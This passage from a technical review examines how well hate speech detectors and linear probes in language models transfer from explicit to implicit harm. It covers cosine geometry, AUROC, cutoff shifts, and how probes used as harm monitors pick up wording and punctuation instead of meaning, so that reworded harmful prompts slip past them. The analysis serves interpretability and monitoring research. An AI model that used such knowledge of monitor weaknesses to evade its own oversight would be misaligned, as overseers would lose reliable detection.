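The two sets of English results conflict less than they seem to. Detectors trained on HateXplain and tested on IHC had similar scores, with 62% in the study of general datasets and 58% (BERT) and 61% (OPT) for Proskurina and colleagues' learned classifiers. The results differ on transfer between explicit datasets. The HateXplain detector scored 70–83% on the other general datasets, whereas Proskurina and colleagues' HateXplain models scored only 47% and 52% on OLID. OLID counts swearing at nobody in particular as offensive, which may make it a poor match for a hate-speech dataset. How much worse detectors appear to do on implicit hate therefore depends heavily on which explicit datasets are used for comparison.

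Detectors can also transfer badly between two datasets that are both supposedly implicit. The classifier that Cheremetiev and colleagues trained on SBIC, using NV-Embed's unmodified output, scored 86% on SBIC and 64% on IHC. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, report similar losses for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. When trained on SBIC, it scored 84% on SBIC and 60% on IHC. When trained on IHC, it scored 78% on IHC and 57% on SBIC. Muhamad and Sari suspect that detectors learn shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as its usual topics and the groups it mentions most.

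To discourage such shortcuts, Muhamad and Sari trained models to represent each hateful post similarly to a plain statement of its implied claim, and differently from harmless posts that resemble it. For models trained on IHC and tested on SBIC, scores rose from 57% to 61% with BERT and from 59% to 65% with HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on text from banned Reddit communities. The gain suggests that reliance on surface features caused some of the drop in performance between datasets, though most of the drop remained.

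A larger model helps more. When Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned NV-Embed itself on IHC, it scored 81% on IHC, 77% on SBIC and 85% on ToxiGen. The ToxiGen score is about 20 points above the best earlier result they cite, and higher than the model's score on IHC, its training dataset. So changing datasets does not have to lower scores by 20 points, and some of the poor transfer in the older literature is due to weak models.

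Part of the remaining difference comes from the labels, so no representation could remove it. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) reduced the labels in two datasets to hate or not hate. In the Davidson dataset of tweets, one annotator's vote for hate is enough if the majority called the tweet offensive, and such tweets make up 69.8% of the hateful examples. In HateXplain, a post needs a majority for hate. A detector that learns one rule perfectly will therefore make mistakes under the other. As *xList-Hate* (2026) points out, definitions of hate speech also differ between legal systems, institutions and scholars, and datasets inherit those differences.

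### Which implicit posts go undetected

Detection varies widely among implicit posts, which the average scores don't show. Proskurina and colleagues used IHC prototypes in models tuned on each of the four datasets, and broke down the IHC results into grievance, incitement, stereotypes and irony. The models did worst on incitement, and those tuned on datasets other than IHC recognised only 40–58% of it.

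Some of these posts are exhortations, and others frame hostility as something neutral or even positive. One of the paper's examples, "White Alabama is counting on you," insults nobody, and a reader needs to know what sort of movement it comes from to recognise it as hateful. A direction that tracks contempt for other groups could easily miss a post that only praises the writer's own group. The misclassified ironic posts were often question-and-answer jokes. If the model represented harm along a family of related directions, we would expect a detector to miss some kinds of post more than others, although a general direction with a badly placed cutoff could also miss the mildest posts.

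The team also measured how many layers a model needs before it can classify a post. They built prototypes at every layer and stopped at the first layer where the post's cosine similarity to one prototype exceeded its similarity to the other by a set margin. For each dataset they chose a margin that cut computation by about 20% and lowered macro-F1 by less than one point.

BERT needed an average of 9.8 layers to classify HateXplain posts and 10.5 to classify SBIC posts. OPT needed 9.5 and 10.2. Most SBIC posts needed at least nine layers, while a substantial share of HateXplain posts needed fewer. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that implicit hate takes more layers to classify, perhaps because the model must first infer what the post implies.

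The other two datasets fit this conclusion poorly. IHC posts exited OPT earlier than posts from any other dataset, after 8.5 layers on average, and OLID posts exited BERT the latest, after 10.7. HateXplain may be unusually easy to classify from vocabulary, since its compilers found posts by searching for abusive terms. BERT's prototypes already scored 61% on it at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, compared with 49–56% on the other three. The result is good evidence that HateXplain and SBIC differ, but weaker evidence that explicit and implicit hate do.

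### The same message in different words

Changing the dataset also changes the platform, the topics, the targets, the annotators and their definition of hate. Rewriting an explicit post as an implicit one keeps the message and target, so if a detector recognises the original but misses the rewrite, the wording is the most likely reason. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* comes closest to this design with the 375 tweets that GPT-4 rewrote.

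The study trained five detectors on explicit hate only and tested them on the rewrites. HateBERT reached a macro-F1 of 56%, and HateXplain, a detector that learns from the words annotators highlighted in the dataset of the same name, reached 55%. Two detectors designed to ignore platform-specific features did better. PEACE, which also uses sentiment and aggression as cues, scored 63%, and HateWATCH scored 68%. The study's own detector, CADET, scored 76%.

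The older detectors did little better than guessing, which supports the view that training on explicit hate teaches detectors mostly to recognise wording. But the study gives no scores for the same detectors on the original tweets, so we can't tell how much their performance dropped. A macro-F1 above 50% also requires harmless examples in the test, but the paper doesn't identify them. The researchers had GPT-4 produce harmless rewrites to check that detectors weren't flagging its style, but left them out of the scores. The manual check may also have removed the subtlest hateful rewrites, because it kept only those in which a person could still see the original prejudice.

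CADET's advantage comes from how it is trained. It starts from the language model RoBERTa and learns separate variables for the writer's intent and style, with a penalty whenever flipping the style variable changes the prediction. Without that penalty, its F1 in one test fell from 99% to 75%. This shows that training can produce a detector that works across styles, which is useful for moderation, but it is little evidence of how RoBERTa represented the two styles beforehand.

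The same study also split four datasets by whether the hate was explicit or implicit, trained detectors on one kind and tested them on the other. BERT trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate in AbuseEval, Caselli and colleagues' relabelled version of OLID, had 100% recall and 14% precision. A detector would get those figures by flagging every post in a test set that was 14% hateful. On IsHate, a collection of posts from several platforms, BERT again had 100% recall, with 69% precision. The resulting F1 of 82% looks respectable but probably comes from the same indiscriminate flagging.

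When BERT was trained on implicit hate, 98–99% of the posts it flagged in these two datasets were hateful, but it found fewer than half of the explicit ones. This fits poorly with a single general direction, which should make overt abuse easy to detect. BERT found many more of the explicit posts in IHC (77%) and in DynaHate (88%), a dataset of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. The study reports no AUROC, so in each case the detector may have ranked the posts well but used a poor cutoff.

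Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) did measure ranking in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They took about 140 hateful English statements that contain no slur, profanity or explicit insult, and compared them with 973 harmless texts chosen to resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A conventional toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.52. It flagged 58% of the implicit hate and 52% of the harmless texts.

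Newer guard models did far better on the same texts. Qwen3Guard reached 0.73 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.84 with eight billion, and PolyGuard, with seven billion, reached 0.87. Individual human annotators still did much better, averaging 99% accuracy across the two classes. The guard models learned from broad collections of safety data, so their scores don't measure how well training on explicit hate alone transfers to implicit hate. The scores do show that current models can usually tell insinuation from harmless text that resembles it, which many detectors trained on overt abuse cannot do.

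## One axis or several?

If a detector trained on insults also works on insinuation, the model may represent explicit and implicit harm along the same direction, or along two directions that only partly align. A researcher could distinguish these cases by computing u_E and u_I, the directions for explicit and implicit harm, at the same layer of a model not fine-tuned to detect hate, and measuring the angle between them. Searches of recent preprints found no study that reports this angle. Proskurina and colleagues come closest, but only in models that they had already fine-tuned to detect hate.

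Researchers have measured the geometry of language models' representations of harmful requests, topics of harm, posts about self-harm, and rhetorical questions. These results bear on implicit harm only by analogy. They are also easy to misread, because a detection score doesn't determine the angle between two directions, and there is no fixed scale for interpreting the cosine of that angle.

### Good detection at 60 degrees

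Suppose that harmless texts scatter evenly around their average activation, with a standard deviation of one unit in every direction, and that implicitly harmful texts scatter in the same way around an average four units away. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC of a direction is

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where s is the distance between the two averages along that direction, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two random texts, and the noise in both counts.

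Along u_I the averages are four units apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If u_E points 60° away from u_I, the averages are only 4 × cos 60° = 2 units apart along u_E, and the AUROC is 0.92. That would still be a strong result for a detector of insinuation, since the best guard model in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's test of implicit hate reached 0.87.

Ablating u_E removes the two units of separation along it but leaves 4 × sin 60° ≈ 3.46 units at right angles to it, and a new probe trained on what remains has an AUROC of 0.99. So u_E detects implicit harm well, yet removing it hardly damages the implicit signal. The table repeats the calculation for other angles.

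| Angle between u_E and u_I | Cosine | AUROC of u_E on implicit harm | AUROC of a new implicit probe after ablating u_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.998 |

When the groups are this far apart, the angle has little effect on detection, and a 45° rotation lowers the score by only 0.02. Ablation is much more sensitive at small angles. With a gap of 30°, a new probe can recover to a score of 0.92 after ablation.

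A separation of four units is a high estimate for social-media posts. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed the difference-in-means direction between self-harm and control posts in four chat models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At the layers where trained probes worked best, the two groups were between 0.71 and 2.08 standard deviations apart along this direction. With a separation of two, u_I would have an AUROC of 0.92, and u_E, at 60° to it, would have 0.76.

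An explicit detector that scores 0.92 on implicit harm could therefore be perfectly aligned in one model and 60° off in another. To distinguish these cases, a study has to report how well u_I does on the same texts. If the noise is even in all directions, the two scores together give the angle θ:

cos θ = Φ⁻¹(AUROC of u_E) / Φ⁻¹(AUROC of u_I)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. In the worked example this is 1.41 / 2.83, or 0.5.

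### How to read a cosine

Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√D, which is 0.016 for Llama 2 7B, whose width is D = 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 between u_E and u_I would be well above chance, but chance is easy to exceed because almost any two sets of English posts share something.

The ceiling matters more. Two estimates of the same direction, made from different texts, don't agree perfectly, and their cosine is the most that anyone should expect from u_E and u_I. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for it. With m texts per class behind each estimate, and a separation of δ noise units, it comes to

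expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 2D/m)

An average over m texts has an error of variance 1/m in each dimension. The difference between two such averages has an error of variance 2/m in each dimension, so over D dimensions the error has a squared length of 2D/m. The errors in two independent estimates of this difference point in unrelated directions, so the dot product of the estimates includes only the squared length of the true separation, δ². The squared length of each estimate also includes the error, which makes it δ² + 2D/m.

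In the worked example, δ² is 16. With 100 texts per class and D = 4,096, the errors contribute 82, and the ceiling is 16/98, or about 0.16. With 2,000 texts per class, they contribute 4, and the ceiling is 0.80. Noise also shrinks the cosine between two different directions, by a factor equal to the geometric mean of their ceilings. A true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.08 with 100 texts per class and as 0.40 with 2,000. A researcher who saw 0.08 might well conclude that the model represents the two kinds of harm along separate directions.

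Directions this noisy can still work as detectors. An estimate from 100 texts has a cosine of about 0.40 (the square root of 0.16) with the true direction, which gives it an AUROC of 0.87. Two good detectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular even though both estimate the same axis.

Real noise is not isotropic (equal in all directions), and the difference is large. Varshney measured the separation between 256 harmful requests and 256 harmless instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 1,536 dimensions. The separation was 33 to 61 times the average noise per dimension, depending on the layer, and estimates from the two halves of the data agreed at 0.978 to 0.994. Some of this separation may be trivial, since the prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca, the two collections that can nearly be distinguished by final punctuation alone.

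A separation of 61 along the direction would imply a perfect detector. Real detectors make mistakes, so the noise along that direction must be well above average. In the toy example, one number determined both the ceiling and the AUROC, but in a real model the overall noise determines the ceiling and the noise along the direction determines the AUROC, so neither noise level can be substituted for the other.

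The ceiling may be lower for hate speech than for requests. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compared pretrained models' representations of 100 hateful sentences and 100 others, and found that the two classes had almost the same average and spread. But overall measures of distance can miss a usable direction. In the worked example, two texts are typically 90.5 units apart if they belong to the same class and 90.6 if they don't, yet a probe along u_I would separate the classes nearly perfectly. A hate direction may well exist in these models, but 100 sentences of each kind may be too few to locate it.

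The safest course is to measure the ceiling by splitting the data in half, computing the direction from each half and taking the cosine between them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this for two directions associated with opposite errors in judging patients' risk. It also subtracts one direction from the other and checks whether the difference ranks new patients correctly. If both are estimates of one direction, the difference is mostly noise and shouldn't do so. The same check would be useful for u_E and u_I if the two estimates are about equally precise. If u_I − u_E separated new implicit texts from harmless ones, the two directions would differ by more than noise.

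A cosine between two directions can be misread without knowing how closely separate estimates of the same direction agree. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports directions for emotions in a speech model, each computed from half of ten speakers. The cosine between the directions for anger and surprise was 0.60, close to the 0.65 between directions for anger from the two halves, so the two emotions were almost as alike as the data could show. Varshney compared a direction computed in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the same direction in a copy that stored its weights in four bits. The cosine was high, at 0.965, but directions computed from half-samples within the four-bit copy had a cosine of 0.980, with a spread of 0.005, so the direction had probably rotated.

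The choice of harmless texts can also make the two directions look similar. Suppose that the explicit, implicit and harmless texts come from three unrelated datasets, and that each average is equally far from the other two. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, and the lines from the harmless corner to the other two are 60° apart. This gives the same cosine of 0.5 and transfer AUROC of 0.92 as the worked example, even though the two harmful datasets share nothing except their difference from the harmless one. Using a separate harmless set matched to each kind of harm would avoid the problem. In the speech model, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both.

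The angle between two class averages also differs from the angle between two directions. In Proskurina and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the margins by which a post had to resemble one average more than the other were small, under 0.2. They suggest this is because hateful and harmless posts mention the same groups and share expressions from African American English. Such overlap can make the angle between two averages small however the model represents hate, and only subtracting one average from the other removes what they share.

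Finally, the two directions have to come from the same layer to be comparable. In Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros' models, self-harm directions from neighbouring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but the averages between directions from the first and last thirds of the network were only 0.14 to 0.38. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports a similar pattern for toxic directions in GPT-2 and Qwen3, with cosines close to 1 for some neighbouring layers and lower ones elsewhere. An explicit direction from layer 10 and an implicit one from layer 25 could therefore look unrelated just because they come from different layers.

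### Harmful requests

Llorente-Saguer's study of April 2026 describes the geometry of harm in the most detail, though only for openly harmful requests. Across the 12 models, directions optimised for ranking had an average AUROC of 0.982, and plain differences in means had 0.975. The two kinds of direction were only 9° apart on average. At a cutoff that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, however, the optimised directions caught 80% of harmful prompts and the plain ones 71%, so directions with similar AUROCs can differ a good deal in how well they work for a monitor.

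The study also includes a real counterpart to the worked example. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction in each base model (the version before it is trained to follow instructions) and applied it to the instruction-tuned version at the same layer. The table compares the base model's direction with the tuned model's own difference in means.

| Model family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC, borrowed | AUROC, own | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms, borrowed | Same, own |
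|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

In Gemma-3, instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 73°, yet the old direction still detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.92. Under the toy model, which assumes even noise, that AUROC would correspond to an angle of about 46°. A direction can therefore transfer well after a larger rotation than the toy model predicts, which makes good transfer even weaker evidence of a shared axis. At the strict cutoff, however, the old direction caught fewer than a fifth of the harmful prompts.

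Random directions also partly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though they averaged 88° from the harm direction, as near to perpendicular as chance predicts. Their AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across the 12 models, after Llorente-Saguer reversed any that ranked harmless prompts higher. On this evidence, a transfer score of 0.7 between explicit and implicit harm would not show that the two directions are aligned at all. Studies of transfer should report how well random directions score on the same texts.

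Llorente-Saguer read one set of prompts in two ways, using either the last token or the largest value in each dimension, and the two resulting directions were also 73° apart. The angle between u_E and u_I is therefore informative only if both directions come from the same reading method.

Llorente-Saguer removed each reading's harm direction and fitted a new one in four instruction-tuned models. The new direction's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 for the largest-value reading and from 0.72 to 0.81 for the last token. The last-token figures are uncertain because the paper gives both 0.81 and 0.60 for Llama-3.2 in what appears to be the same test. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the signal within each reading is concentrated along one direction.

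This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because removing the difference in means makes the two averages coincide whatever the signal consists of. If harmful prompts differed from harmless ones in ten independent features, the difference in means would be the sum of all ten, and removing that one direction would still make the averages identical. A new linear direction would then do little to separate the groups, even though the model had represented ten distinct features. The signal that survived in the experiment may come from differences in the groups' spread, or from test prompts whose averages didn't quite match those of the prompts used for fitting.

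Ablation is more informative when the direction comes from one kind of data and the test from another. For example, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction and found that detection from the largest values was almost unchanged. With chat-formatted prompts, the difference in means computed from the largest values kept 89–98% of its length. The corresponding test for implicit harm, described in the worked example, is to remove u_E and then fit a new probe to implicit texts.

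### Topics of harm

Dividing harm into finer categories shows whether the number of directions grows with the number of categories. In July 2025, Shah and colleagues trained their 55 topic probes on the output of each layer's attention step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This step brings in information from earlier tokens. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

They used singular value decomposition to measure how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy. This method re-expresses the vectors in perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length each accounts for. The effective rank, which is the number of these directions needed to reach a chosen share of that total (here 95%), was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the probe vectors are about equally long, a typical topic's direction in those layers is within about 13° of the dominant direction.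 Taken at face value, this is the strongest geometric evidence for one general direction of harm.

This result shouldn't be taken at face value, because some of what the 55 probe directions have in common isn't harm. Each probe was trained on ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. The harmful prompts all came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so any difference between the datasets affects all 55 directions. Shah and colleagues also tested whether the combined probes could distinguish harmful requests in HarmBench from school mathematics problems. This should be easy, but accuracy averaged only 65%. The words that most activated both the weapons probe and the data theft probe included "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

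The small differences between topics don't seem very meaningful either. When Shah and colleagues clustered the 55 directions, the clusters matched the dataset's broader themes no better than chance. The study therefore provides little evidence that the directions are organised by subject, though ten prompts per topic were probably too few to reveal such a pattern.

They also removed each topic's direction and trained a new probe. Average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%, which they take as a sign that each topic may span more than one direction. This looks like the opposite of Llorente-Saguer's collapse, but the two studies removed different things. A trained probe's vector usually tilts away from the line between the two averages, so deleting it leaves a gap between them that a second probe can use. The contrast may reflect what each study removed more than how the models represent harm.

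In 2026, Maruyama and Pace tracked such directions across 39 published snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, from its random initial weights to the finished chat model. At layer 15 of each snapshot, they computed a difference in means for each of seven harm categories, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category and ordinary instructions as the harmless class. They also computed a general direction from all seven categories together.

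The categories never merged. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed in a fairly tight cluster throughout training. Discrimination stayed at an intermediate distance from the general harm direction, hate speech was somewhat further away, and privacy violations were furthest. Each category's distance from the general direction settled within the first few thousand training steps and changed little until supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example answers. During fine-tuning, hate speech and privacy violations moved closer to the general direction but did not reach it.

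If fine-tuning a model to behave as an assistant draws the outlying kinds of harm together, the angle between explicit and implicit harm (u_E and u_I) could be smaller in a chat model than in its base model, so measuring it in one wouldn't establish it for the other.

The early snapshots are a reason for caution about the other results. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, yet its directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, and part of the clustering was already visible. Maruyama and Pace attribute this to vocabulary and format. Their method also creates some similarity between directions, because every category uses the same harmless source and the general direction includes each category they compared with it. They leave open whether hate speech differs from the other categories because of the dataset, the annotation or the model. In any case,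 the categories are topics, so a hate-speech category can mix slurs with insinuation.

### Indirect meaning in other kinds of text

Rhetorical questions are closer to the implicit-explicit distinction, since a reader has to infer that the speaker doesn't want an answer. Yao and colleagues (April 2026) studied them in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B without changing either model. Their probes transferred between tweets and Reddit comments, but the cosine similarity between the two datasets' directions was typically only 0.2 to 0.4.

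Yao and colleagues conclude that the models represent rhetorical questions along several directions. The example texts support this conclusion, because the two directions favoured noticeably different kinds of question. The cosines alone are less convincing. Even within a single dataset, the cosine between the difference in means and a trained probe was only about 0.5 for Reddit and mostly below 0.7 for Twitter, so much of the gap between datasets could arise without any difference in the concept. The Reddit training set has just 384 passages, which would further lower the highest cosine we could expect between datasets.

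The low overlap between the two rankings needs a similar adjustment. If two directions rank the same texts, their top fifths overlap by about 0.11 by chance alone. The overlap between datasets was often below 0.2, not much above chance, but even two methods applied to one dataset gave an overlap of only about 0.25. Both directions also tended to rank long passages highly. The top 3% of Reddit passages averaged 151 tokens under one direction and 116 under the other, against 58.5 for the whole dataset, so some of what the directions share may be length.

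Posts about self-harm can combine harm with figurative language. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained probes on two datasets. The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.97 on the dataset with cleaner labels and 0.70 to 0.82 on X-Sensitive, which contains more figurative language. Most of the X-Sensitive posts the probes missed were figurative or mentioned self-harm in legal, news or pop-culture contexts. False alarms came mainly from mental-health campaigns, content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis, which use the vocabulary of self-harm without expressing it.

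Such errors could arise on a single axis if figurative posts score lower on it than plain ones, or if figurative posts have their own direction but are too few to have much effect on the probe. Fitting separate directions to the plain and figurative posts would help distinguish these explanations. The fitting method would also matter. In Gemma-3-4B, the trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the cleaner dataset, whereas the difference in means separated the groups by 1.18 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80.

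## Does the direction respond to meaning or to wording?

Comparing two harm directions is informative only if both respond to harm rather than to the usual wording of harmful texts. Nearly all the experiments that test this use requests to chat models, so their results apply to implied hate only by analogy.

### Probes that fail on new datasets

The best-known case that the direction responds to wording is *False Sense of Security*, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2025. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the last token's activation at the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training, with harmful requests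 from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless ones from Dolly.

On Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, the probe trained with BeaverTailsEval correctly classified 99.6% of held-out prompts from its own datasets, but recognised only 29.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 34.2% of those in AdvBench. The probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions recognised 7.5% and 11.9%, respectively. Larger models did not help. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the ForbiddenQuestions probe recognised about 0.5% of harmful prompts.

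To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the text of the prompt. For each word or short phrase, the classifier takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to appear in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, then adds these values to score the prompt. Its accuracy was 84–100%, and usually above 95%, but the tests used only prompts from the training datasets. The results show that vocabulary is enough to tell the datasets apart, but they don't prove that the probes relied on it.

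In a more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that tracked harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. The Gemma probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench did so for only 24.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, and the figure ranged from 8% to 37% across all the models and datasets in this test. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned AdvBench prompts to break up their instructional phrasing, the share classified as harmless rose to 82.7% for the Gemma probe, 96.0% for the Llama probe and 99.8% for the Qwen probe.

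These probes clearly responded to phrasing, but they may also have responded to content. The experiment can't rule that out because Wang and colleagues reworded only the cleaned prompts, not the harmful ones. If the probes still flagged harmful prompts after rewording, they must have picked up something about the content too. Phrasing would explain nearly all of the results if they classified those prompts as harmless.

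When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5–100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. So the failure is in the direction the probe found, and the same activations may contain a better one.

### A good ranking with a bad cutoff

A difference in metrics may explain why these results seem to contradict Llorente-Saguer, whose directions had an average AUROC of about 0.96 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench without training on prompts from either. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a probe's "accuracy" on them is its recall at a cutoff fixed during training, whereas AUROC does not depend on a cutoff.

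A toy example shows how both results could hold. Suppose harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and their averages are 2.5 apart. The AUROC is then Φ(2.5/√2), or 0.96. Now suppose every score is 1.75 lower on a new dataset, while the cutoff stays midway between the old averages.

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | Recall at a cutoff of 1.25 | False alarms |
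|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 89% | 11% |
| New data | −1.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 31% | 0.1% |

The detector still ranks the prompts as well as before, but it now misses more than two thirds of the harmful ones. This could reconcile the two studies, but nobody has shown that it does. Wang and colleagues give no AUROC for the new datasets, so we can't tell how well their probes ranked the prompts.

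Cutoffs have failed in this way in other studies. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and set a cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset. It caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another, because those prompts received lower scores. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that rewording requests lowered a monitor's AUROC by at most 0.03 but changed many of its verdicts. Outside harm detection, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a cutoff tuned on one style of medical writing did not transfer to another, even where the AUROC transferred.

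*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a follow-up that cites *False Sense of Security*, also found better transfer than that paper's recall figures suggest, at least in some models. On sources of malicious prompts left out of training, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 for a Gemma model, 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.96 for a Qwen model. Adding an instruction to classify the input raised Gemma's figure to 0.93. In wider tests, asking for the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore don't claim that the probes detect harmfulness itself.

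But a shifted cutoff can't fully explain Wang and colleagues' results. If all scores had dropped, false alarms would have dropped too, yet the Gemma probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 15.4% of Dolly's harmless prompts. If scores on each dataset follow bell curves of equal width, flagging 15.4% of Dolly and 29.5% of HarmBench corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.63. The probe could have flagged at most about 1% of the held-out Alpaca prompts, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90 or more for HarmBench against Alpaca. So the probe may have ranked HarmBench well above Alpaca but only slightly above Dolly. Llorente-Saguer's harmless prompts included Alpaca but not Dolly.

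The studies also differ in several other ways, any of which might matter.

| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions | AdvBench |
| Activation | Last token | Largest value in each dimension across all tokens |
| Layer | Last | The one that worked best on separate validation prompts |
| Classifier | Support vector machine, which puts its boundary as far as it can from both classes | A direction optimised for ranking |
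| Models | Chat models, 4 to 72 billion parameters | Base, chat and refusal-removed models, mostly 0.5 to 1.3 billion |

The choice of layer is probably not the main reason. Wang and colleagues also trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval using the first and middle layers of three models, and these probes still detected only 23–46% of AdvBench. At the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, accuracy on the training datasets was already 94–98%, which suggests the datasets differ in something quite superficial.

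### Full stops, commands and questions

The superficial difference can be as small as the full stop that ends every AdvBench prompt. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUROC is

AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of harmful prompts with it − share of harmless prompts with it)

By Llorente-Saguer's count, only 0.1% of Alpaca prompts end in punctuation, so the AUROC here is 0.9995.

A probe that reads the last token is especially vulnerable to this problem, since the last token of an unformatted AdvBench prompt is the full stop. Full stops could also explain why Wang and colleagues' probes flagged some cleaned prompts, because changing "bomb" to "bread" leaves the full stop in place. But they are at most part of the explanation, since the Gemma probe did just as badly on cleaned HarmBench prompts, classifying only 24.5% of them as harmless, and HarmBench prompts have no final punctuation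 by Llorente-Saguer's count.

Register, the style of language that suits a situation, is harder to remove. Examples are the imperatives of a command and the declarative sentences of an encyclopedia. A 2026 forum post argues that the refusal direction follows register rather than danger. Steering a chat model along this direction makes it decline requests. The post's evidence came from 20 sets of four sentences. One set contained a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a statement about how people make each. In all nine models, changing the command to a statement moved the score along the direction much more than changing the candle to a bomb. Most of the harmless sentences scored higher than their harmful counterparts.

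One objection is that this was not the usual refusal direction. Researchers normally compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, but this direction came from pairs of stock phrases that open a refusal or an acceptance. The argument's answer to this objection is a second direction, built from matched harmful and harmless commands, that also varied mostly with register. But that direction was the first principal component of the differences between the pairs, the line along which the differences vary most. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference. For matched pairs, this average equals the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless commands, so the subtraction could remove the harm direction before the component is computed.

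A direction can also respond strongly to register and still rank harmful commands above harmless ones, because register affects both scores similarly when both texts are commands. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist of instructions, so the difference between commands and statements can't explain why a direction separates them. The concern about register is stronger when the register changes between training and testing.

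Results differ on XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, all written as questions. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of them, an error the researchers attribute to trigger words. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used a version of Llorente-Saguer's method on five models and found that directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged at most 1.2%. The form of the prompts might explain both results. A probe trained on harmful questions could flag XSTest prompts because they are questions, while one trained on AdvBench's harmful commands could leave them unflagged because they aren't commands.

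### Crossing harm with alarming wording

To separate meaning from wording, a researcher needs texts in which they vary independently. That means filling four cells.

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How can I kill a person? | A request for help with insider trading |
| Harmless | How can I kill a Python process? | Give three tips for staying healthy |

Most datasets fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which can't separate the two explanations. Suppose that a prompt's score is

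score = a·H + b·W

where H is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and W is 1 for alarming wording and 0 for plain wording. One direction might respond mainly to harm (a = 3, b = 1) and another mainly to wording (a = 1, b = 3). Both put harmful, alarming prompts 4 units above harmless, plain ones, so the usual test gives them the same result. On the other diagonal they disagree. The first direction puts harmful, plain prompts 2 units above harmless, alarming ones, and the second puts them 2 units below.

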